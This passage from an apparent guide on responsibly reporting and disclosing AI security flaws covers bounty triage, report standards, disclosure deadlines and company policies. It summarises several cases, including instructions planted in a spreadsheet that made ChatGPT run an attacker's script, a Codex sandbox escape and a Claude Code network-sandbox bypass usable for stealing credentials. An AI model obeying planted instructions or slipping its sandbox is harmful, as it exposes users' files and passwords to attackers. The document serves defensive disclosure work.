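The case is now public on Bugcrowd and includes OpenAI's position. OpenAI accepts that Uzonyi saw unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the information was another person's. Uzonyi says it did, but nothing in the log supports his statement.

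He also argues that the report went from rejected to critical with no change in the evidence, only a more careful review. The log doesn't show what the review examined. OpenAI may have checked his conversation, or it may have found the fault some other way and then linked it to his report.

### Why only the company could settle it

OpenAI's wording is compatible with two very different events. In one, a fault put another user's data into the text the model received. Uzonyi suggests two ways this could happen, though he tested neither. Services save the results of earlier computations to avoid repeating them, and a mix-up could attach one user's saved text to another's request. Or a search through uploaded files could have skipped the filter that limits it to the user's own files.

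In the other case, a real fault caused the model to invent the data, as had already happened at OpenAI. In May 2025, another researcher reported that a transcription model was returning what looked like other people's chats. The replies were coherent and came in several languages, and one was a detailed financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it had no such figures, which seemed to prove that the text came from someone else's session.

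Seven weeks later, OpenAI explained that audio above a length limit had been cut down to an empty request, so the model started from a random word fragment and continued from there. The researcher then noticed that most of the financial figures were suspiciously round and did not match public records, and apologized for calling it a leak. The bug was real and OpenAI fixed it, but the model had invented the data. The record that Uzonyi saw could also have been invented.

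Repeating the prompt would not have settled the question either, because a leak that depends on two users' requests colliding may never happen again, and a fault that makes a model invent things may recur every time. Only the company can see the useful evidence, which is what the model received before it replied. If the company's records show another user's file in that input, the data leaked, and the company can identify the person and tell them. If the records show an empty request, the model made everything up.

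Uzonyi believes that OpenAI compared the output with its records, but acknowledges that he is inferring this. He proposes that companies check their records before closing such a report. This is sound when the report identifies a particular conversation, since a reviewer can look that conversation up, but checking every vague claim of a leak would take a lot of work.

The report should give the time, the account and the conversation's link or identifier, and say whether web search, memory or uploaded files were in use. With these details, the company can more easily find the reply in its own systems and check it. Reporting quickly also helps, because companies may not keep detailed records for long.

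### How AI-written reports changed triage

Reviewers have less time for such checks because AI has made reports very easy to produce. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures on his blog. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) says that curl was receiving about two security reports a week. About 20 per cent were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and only about 5 per cent of the year's reports had identified real vulnerabilities.

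Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. Curl ended its bug bounty at the start of February 2026.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that slop was no longer a problem, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI boom. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent junk in the hope of money, but it can't explain why the total doubled. Better AI tools are a more likely cause.

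By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg saying the team had never been under such pressure. Two reports a week with 5 per cent confirmed gives one real vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week with 15 per cent confirmed gives about one a week. Reports that were not vulnerabilities only tripled, but each real one needs a fix, an announcement and usually a CVE.

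The curl team accepted no security reports from July 1 to August 3 (Pinggy, *curl's Summer of Bliss*, 2026). In the autumn, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 flaws and come out early because one of them was significant.

Many of the better reports describe real bugs that attackers can't exploit. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the results for 45 findings from an automated scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Among curl's other reports that year, about 43 per cent described ordinary bugs. Similarly, a tester may be right that a prompt box runs code but fail to show that the code crosses a security boundary.

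*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry as at curl, which attracts more attention than most projects. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, estimates that useful reports and noise have both increased about tenfold, and says that triage queues are breaking because they were designed never to miss anything. He also asks researchers not to attack individual reviewers, whose work is harder than it looks. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a serious consequence of this overload, in which a valuable finding got lost among AI-written reports to Apple.

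Platforms are responding with more automation. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says that HackerOne had a record third quarter, up 22 per cent on the second. HackenProof, a smaller platform, handles 70 per cent of its reports without a human and aims for 85 per cent by the end of the year. These systems should work well for a finding like the one in the sales box, which anyone with access can check by comparing two hashes. They suit a case like Uzonyi's much less well, because software that only tries to reproduce a report would probably close it, as the first reviewer did.

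A short report with evidence near the top is more useful than a long one. An alarming title helps little, since so many people now call their findings critical. A tester who used AI to write the report should check every sentence against the log, because one invented detail can make a reviewer dismiss a real flaw.

### A standard report and a shared channel

A tester who finds a flaw that affects several companies has to fill in a different form for each. Researchers have been trying to change this for several years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the established process for disclosing software vulnerabilities to a wider range of AI flaws. The 34-author paper of 2025 then supplied a standard report form. According to Longpre and Appel, the form records the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of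 the company's policies it violates, with tags to help reviewers set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often that output appears.

CERT/CC's experience suggests that much of the older process still applies. Carnegie Mellon started a response team for AI security in August 2023, mainly to serve defence and national security organizations. *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2024) reports what its leaders had concluded after about six months of work. They said that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and can occur anywhere in a system, and that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and diagnosis harder. The sales box fits this description. Its flaw is familiar, a program running with too many permissions, but a reviewer has to work out which of four components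 is responsible.

FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, tries to turn these ideas into a working service. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, they estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. With FLARE-AI, a person goes through these steps:

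1. They answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last question leads to advice on contacting the authorities, and the form goes no further.
2. They fill in six required fields, and can complete up to 30. The form shows only questions relevant to the case.
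3. They download a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.
4. They choose who should receive it from a list of developers, coordinators and databases, on which the likely recipients are already selected.

The last step, delivering the report, is mostly unfinished. Zhu and colleagues say that only a few organizations have agreed to receive reports directly, and that for the others the demonstration produces a list of recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University describes one working connection, to the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC staff review each report and contact the affected companies if the flaw warrants it.

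FLARE-AI would help most with a flaw in a widely used model or add-on. Longpre and colleagues explain that naming a model as the affected system automatically adds its developer to the list of recipients. A tester who names Claude in a report about the sales box would therefore alert Anthropic to a flaw in the shop's server. The tester should name the library or the website instead, and check the list before sending anything. The shop probably won't be on the list, so it will still need its own email.

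Easier distribution also has drawbacks. If one submission can reach dozens of organizations, a worthless report can waste time at all of them, and a good one gives more people the details of an unfixed flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the security risk and let the reporter choose the recipients. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster triage. A bill introduced by three members of Congress in 2026 would support such efforts by requiring NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database.

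## When and what to publish

After reporting a flaw in a prompt box, the tester has to decide when to publish it and how much to reveal. Most security researchers practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure: they report a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and agree with them on a publication date. Researchers call the period of secrecy before that date an embargo.

The alternatives are to publish everything at once or never publish. Immediate publication lets users protect themselves without waiting for the company. If the shop's suppliers learned that any of them could run programs on its server, they could demand that it switch off the sales box that day. But attackers would read the same article, and some would act before the shop did. Permanent silence gives attackers no help, but a company that can count on it has little reason to hurry. Visitors have nothing to install once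 a website has repaired its own server, but silence leaves the operators of other sites with the same component unaware of the flaw.

Earlier research found neither extreme best for society, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC also argues against silence because, in its experience, when no responsible body discloses flaws, the people who discover them often feel they have to publish to force the company to act.

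### The usual deadlines

A deadline keeps an embargo from becoming permanent. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. According to Government Technology, it announced the same limit in October 2000 and said it would continue to withhold code that exploits a flaw. CERT/CC thinks large organizations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. It negotiates with the companies involved, and may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard.

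Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows more time. Under its *90+30 policy*, a company has 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, which gives users time to install the fix.

Suppose the tester traces the sales box's flaw to an open-source library and reports it to the developers on December 1, 2026.

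| What happens next | Publication under CERT/CC's 45 days | Publication under Project Zero's 90+30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The developers release a fix on January 17 (day 47) | January 15, unless they negotiate a later date | February 16 (day 77) |
| The developers never release a fix | January 15 | March 1 (day 90) |
| The developers ask for a 14-day grace period and release a fix on March 12 (day 101) | January 15, unless they negotiate a later date | March 31 (day 120) |
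| Attackers are already using the flaw on December 1, and no fix appears | Probably before January 15 | December 8 (day 7) |

*Publication dates for a flaw reported on December 1, 2026. The CERT/CC column assumes that CERT/CC contacted the developers that day.*

CERT/CC counts the time until publication from its own first attempt to contact the developers. If the tester waits two weeks for an answer before asking CERT/CC for help, and CERT/CC writes to the developers on December 17, its target publication date moves to January 31.

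Firm deadlines seem to make companies respond faster. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that it extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines. Over seven years, one company's response time fell by 40 per cent, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. These figures come from the team that set the policy, and the companies may have had other reasons to improve.

Google Project Zero also publishes a running list of its reports, *Reporting Transparency*. On November 3, 2026, it listed 57 of that year's reports as closed. Companies had closed 54 within 90 days, but only 29 within 45 days and 19 within 30. Another six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Most of the listed flaws were in software that runs on phones and computers, where a fix needs careful testing. The shop only has to switch off its sales box, so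 a tester can reasonably suggest a much earlier date.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for, and what they do themselves

In its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic says it "fully" supports researchers' right to publish what they find. It also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to the public or any third party until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic answers promptly, but if the policy is read literally, a researcher who never gets an answer can never publish. That researcher also couldn't ask CERT/CC for help, because it is a third party. Anthropic does leave people free to report similar flaws to other organizations.

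In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises companies that receive vulnerability reports. It recommends that a company's policy give time frames for both the fix and the publication, and it advises against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's clause does not meet the recommendation on time frames.

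Anthropic is stricter with other organizations when its own models find flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a disclosure deadline of 30 days for the two most serious grades of flaw and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. These deadlines apply to reports made on or after January 1, 2027, and earlier reports have 90 days. A developer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If a developer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and to publish at the deadline.

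Anthropic can repair its own service for everyone at once, whereas these rules mostly concern open-source software that many people have to update. That is a poor reason for an open-ended wait, because a company that can repair a flaw centrally should need less time. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking in the first report when Anthropic expects to confirm a publication date.

OpenAI does not set fixed deadlines for flaws it finds in other organizations' software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that AI models will probably find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes only with the developer's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the developer is unreachable or has not acted diligently,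 or if publication is essential to protect the public interest.

OpenAI's policy therefore allows developers more time than Anthropic's policy for flaws it reports to others. Both leave the final decision to publish with the finder, whereas Anthropic's bounty policy leaves it with Anthropic, the company that has the flaw. A researcher who published a flaw in Anthropic's systems after months of inaction, as OpenAI reserves the right to do with other developers' flaws, would break Anthropic's rules and might lose its safe harbour protection.

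### When a company rejects a report

OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and change software projects and to run commands. It runs some of its work in a sandbox. Researchers at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes flaws on to the companies responsible, found that malicious JavaScript in a project could escape from this sandbox. If a user had Codex process such a project, the attacker's code would run with the user's own permissions. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), which has the number ZDI-26-305, includes a log of the exchange with OpenAI:

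- **February 24:** ZDI reported the flaw, and OpenAI acknowledged the report the next day.
- **March 5 to 9:** OpenAI asked for technical clarification, and ZDI supplied more details.
- **April 6:** OpenAI told ZDI that it had reproduced the behaviour.
- **April 13:** OpenAI rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. ZDI answered that it does not accept bounties and asked when a fix would come. OpenAI replied that the flaw was not in the default version of Codex.
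- **April 17:** ZDI told OpenAI that it intended to publish.
- **April 28:** ZDI published the advisory, 63 days after its report, without a fix from OpenAI.

OpenAI's first reason for rejecting the report determines only whether it owes anyone money. The second concerns how many users were at risk, but OpenAI had already reproduced the behaviour, so the flaw was real for anyone who used the affected part. ZDI had good grounds to publish, and it left out the attack code. Its advice that users restrict their use of Codex altogether was less helpful, because people who had only the default version may not have been exposed.

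A tester can follow much the same order with any company that refuses or stalls:

1. Ask whether the company plans a fix and when. If it considers the behaviour intended, ask it to confirm this in writing and to say whether it objects to publication.
2. Try another contact, such as the company's bounty platform or a named member of its security staff.
3. Ask CERT/CC to step in. It may decline, but if it accepts the case, it contacts the company and begins planning publication.
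4. Tell the company the date of publication and send it the draft, so that it can correct mistakes or add a statement.
5. Publish a limited account on that date.

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that some reporters give notice and then publish when a company stops responding. The notice should state a plan and ask for nothing in return. Anthropic's bounty policy forbids demanding payment as a condition of disclosure or threatening irresponsible publication, and a message such as "fix this or I publish" could look like a threat.

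If "out of scope" means only that the company won't pay for the report, the company has little basis for asking the tester to keep the flaw private. If the company never permitted the test, an article about the flaw also publicly documents unauthorized access, so the tester should see a lawyer before publishing.

### A report that nobody read

Some companies delay unintentionally. The security company PromptArmor examined ChatGPT for Google Sheets, an extension that lets ChatGPT work inside a spreadsheet. It found that instructions planted in an imported sheet could make ChatGPT run an attacker's script with the permissions the user had given the extension. The script could, for example, open a fake login window. The attack worked even if the user had turned off automatic edits.

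PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on May 8, 2026, and followed up several times, but received only an automated reply. It then published its findings, along with the setting that lets an organization control access to the extension. PromptArmor explained that OpenAI had not documented that the model could run privileged scripts, so users could not judge the risk.

A member of OpenAI's security team replied on Hacker News, a public discussion site for programmers, that the report had "slipped through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". They said OpenAI had removed the model's ability to write this kind of script, was reconsidering how it isolated the extension, and would review similar features in other products.

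Publication led to a quick repair here, though a coordinator might also have achieved one by finding a person at OpenAI who would read the report. A company's silence can be an accident, as this case shows, which is a good reason to try a second contact before publishing. One reader objected that in the demonstration the user had told ChatGPT to follow the steps in the sheet, so the attacker had fooled the user and not the model. But people often ask for this kind of help, and few would expect such a request to start a program with access to their files.

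### A fix without an announcement

A company can also fix a flaw without telling its users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a network sandbox that restricts which internet addresses its programs can contact. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found a way around it. The filter checked how an address ended, but the operating system stopped reading at a special character in the middle, so an address that looked approved could lead to an attacker's server. The flaw affected users who had approved a group of addresses, such as everything under google.com. Combined with prompt injection, it could have let an attacker steal passwords and source code.

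Guan reported the flaw on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic said its own staff had found the flaw first, put the fix in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan did not dispute this timeline to The Register, although his write-up says the problem ended in version 2.1.90. He objected that Anthropic had issued no CVE, security advisory or changelog note. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies may reasonably differ over CVEs, "but the advisory is a must".

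Anthropic's reply explains why it treated the report as a duplicate but does not answer Guan's objection. The public fix was in a separate library that Guan thinks most Claude Code users don't know exists. Attackers have more reason than users to read such changes, and AI helps them do it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case in which turning a patch into an exploit took half an hour, when it used to take experts days. Attackers may therefore learn more than users do from a fix that is public but unannounced.

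Automatic updates would have protected many people from new attacks, but they would not have learned from an update that their sandbox had been open to this attack since its general release on October 20, 2025, or that they should consider changing their passwords. Guan advised users with sensitive credentials to treat those five and a half months as a potential data leak. This is sensible, though neither article reports any attacks.

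An earlier flaw in the same sandbox led to a similar dispute. Until November 26, 2025, a setting that should have blocked every connection allowed all of them. Anthropic assigned CVE-2025-66479 to the library but refused a separate CVE for Claude Code, because "The root cause is in the library". Lyons credits Guan with finding this flaw too, while SecurityWeek credits another researcher. Anthropic does publicize some flaws in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reproduces a February advisory for a different flaw, with instructions for people who update by hand to install the latest version.

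### Why hosted AI features often have no CVE

Users of a library such as PandasAI can look up a CVE to see whether their version is vulnerable. A CVE is less useful for a feature that runs only on a company's own servers, because customers see no version number and have no update to install. By the time the public hears of the flaw, the company has often fixed it for everyone.

This explains why many hosted AI features have no CVEs, but it does not justify saying nothing, because customers may still need to change a password or find out whether someone read their data. Practice also varies. The Copilot sandbox escape described earlier received a CVE even though Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. The argument against assigning a CVE is weakest for Claude Code's sandbox, because users run it on their own machines in numbered versions.

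CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, usually for their own products. In the July 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend that companies assign CVEs to flaws in their products, whether outsiders or their own staff found them, and publish each record promptly after confirming and mitigating the flaw. They also advise against silent fixes and ask for advisories that anyone can read without logging in. By this standard, Anthropic should have announced the fix that Guan complained about. However, the guidance came out two months after the dispute and is not legally binding.

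The guidance applies to online service providers as well as software makers, but a flaw in a hosted service won't necessarily get a CVE. The guidance refers companies to the CVE Program's operational rules to decide whether a report warrants one. If a company that is a numbering authority declines to assign a CVE, CERT/CC can assign one in a case that it coordinates and considers eligible.

For the sales box, what to publish depends on where the fault is. If it is in the library, the tester should ask the library's developers for a CVE identifier, since other sites need to know. If the shop alone made the mistake, a public identifier would help hardly anyone. The shop should tell its suppliers about the fault directly, particularly if its logs show that someone opened their figures.

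### Do long embargoes still make sense?

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and only if the developers use the time to repair it. AI tools have made both conditions less likely to hold. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, started a debate about this on a security mailing list. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He later added that his projects already limited embargoes to 90 days but could barely manage the number of private reports.

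Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, now releases fixes as soon as he can and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. "Embargoes now play against security," Tarreau wrote, because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He thinks even a small model can find such flaws if a determined person runs it several times.

In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, suggested to Tarreau that the project treat every security bug found by AI as public. He later told contributors that if they had found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the kernel's new documentation takes a similar position, on the grounds that several researchers tend to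 find these bugs at the same time. The project still keeps a private list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and affect many users. It also asks people not to post exploit code publicly, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

An embargo can fail within hours, as happened with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim and Linux distributors had agreed to keep the flaw secret for five days so that they could prepare fixes together, but other people who had found it independently broke the embargo, The Decoder reports.

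The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. Two invented rates illustrate this. If the chance of rediscovery is 5 per cent each month, it is about 14 per cent over three months (1 − 0.95³), and the flaw will probably stay secret. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the three-month chance is about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³), and a 90-day embargo will usually fail. Dirty Frag shows that rediscovery can be very fast, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

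Some people who report flaws oppose open handling. A contributor posting as ROI AI had reported a dozen problems to OpenStack, an open-source cloud project for which Stanley handles security reports. The contributor said that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or duplicates. Disappointed to see a serious one made public, the contributor wrote: "If I had know that would happen, I wouldn't have reported it." If many researchers feel the same way, public handling could leave developers with fewer reports of the flaws they most need to hear about.

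Shorter deadlines also don't help overworked developers fix flaws faster. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. Some of the reports were probably recent, and developers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. But if researchers publish flaws much faster than developers fix them, attackers will get details of many they can still exploit. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's 30-day limit, although its promises to review each finding, suggest patches where it can and avoid flooding a project should help.

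CISA and its partners take a middle position. They recommend agreeing on an embargo that leaves enough time to develop and test a fix. But they warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. The Linux kernel project leaves time for a fix by counting the embargo from when the fix is ready instead of from when the bug is reported. Its *Security bugs* documentation allows people to delay the release of a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

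The kernel debate applies only partly to prompt boxes. Anyone can point an AI tool at the kernel's public source code, while the code behind a shop's website is usually private. But some prompt boxes run commands when someone asks, as the LLMSmith study found. How hard the flaw was to find matters more than whether the tester used AI to find it. If an ordinary sentence was enough, the tester should assume that others will try it and ask the shop to disable code execution within days. A library's developers may still need 45 to 90 days before the flaw is published, with an earlier publication date if they finish sooner or attacks begin.

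Stanley also worried that AI services might train on users' prompts and later reveal an embargoed flaw to someone else. He gave no example, but testers can avoid the risk by keeping details of the flaw out of any AI service that trains on users' conversations.

### What to withhold when a prompt works on many sites

Sometimes the same prompt works on hundreds of websites, and no single company can fix them all. Researchers can't wait for a complete fix before publishing, because prompt injection may never have one. In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI tool every day. Willison (2025) notes in *The Summer of Johann* that an alarming number were still unfixed 90 or 120 days after Rehberger had reported them. It seemed to Willison that this was mostly because a fix would have made the tools much less useful. Rehberger published anyway so that users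 could protect themselves and make informed decisions.

A tester can publish the flaw in the sales box once operators have had time to add a sandbox or switch the feature off, even if the model remains easy to manipulate.

| Detail | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The affected component and versions | Yes | Operators need to know whether they use it |
| How a visitor's text reaches the program that runs code | Yes, in general terms | Developers can look for the same mistake in their own software |
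| Settings or a sandbox that prevent the damage | Yes, near the top | Operators can act on it at once |
| A harmless test, such as calculating a hash | Yes | Operators can check their own sites without an attack |
| The exact wording that gets past a model's refusals | Not while many sites are exposed | Anyone could copy it |
| A program that finds or attacks vulnerable sites | No | It saves attackers most of the work |
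| Names of sites that are still vulnerable | No | It gives attackers a list of targets |
| Passwords, personal data or internal machine names | No | They help attackers or harm other people, and readers don't need them |

*Suggested choices for a flaw that affects many websites.*

Withholding the exact wording of an attack prompt may give only limited protection, because a model often responds to many versions of a request and a skilled reader can invent another. Defenders may also want the original to test their filters, and the tester can send it privately to the component's developers and to operators who can prove who they are. A list of vulnerable sites is much harder for an attacker to reproduce, as the long search for applications in the LLMSmith study showed.

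When a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects, Anthropic aims to tell every affected maintainer before the finding becomes public. A lone tester cannot write to thousands of shops, but can report a flaw in a chatbot add-on to its maker, which has a list of its customers.

Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The method suits a large product because attackers learn little from its name alone. A chatbot add-on may have only one text box, so announcing that it has a serious flaw would show attackers where to start. For such a small product, the tester should give early notice only if operators can switch the feature off immediately.
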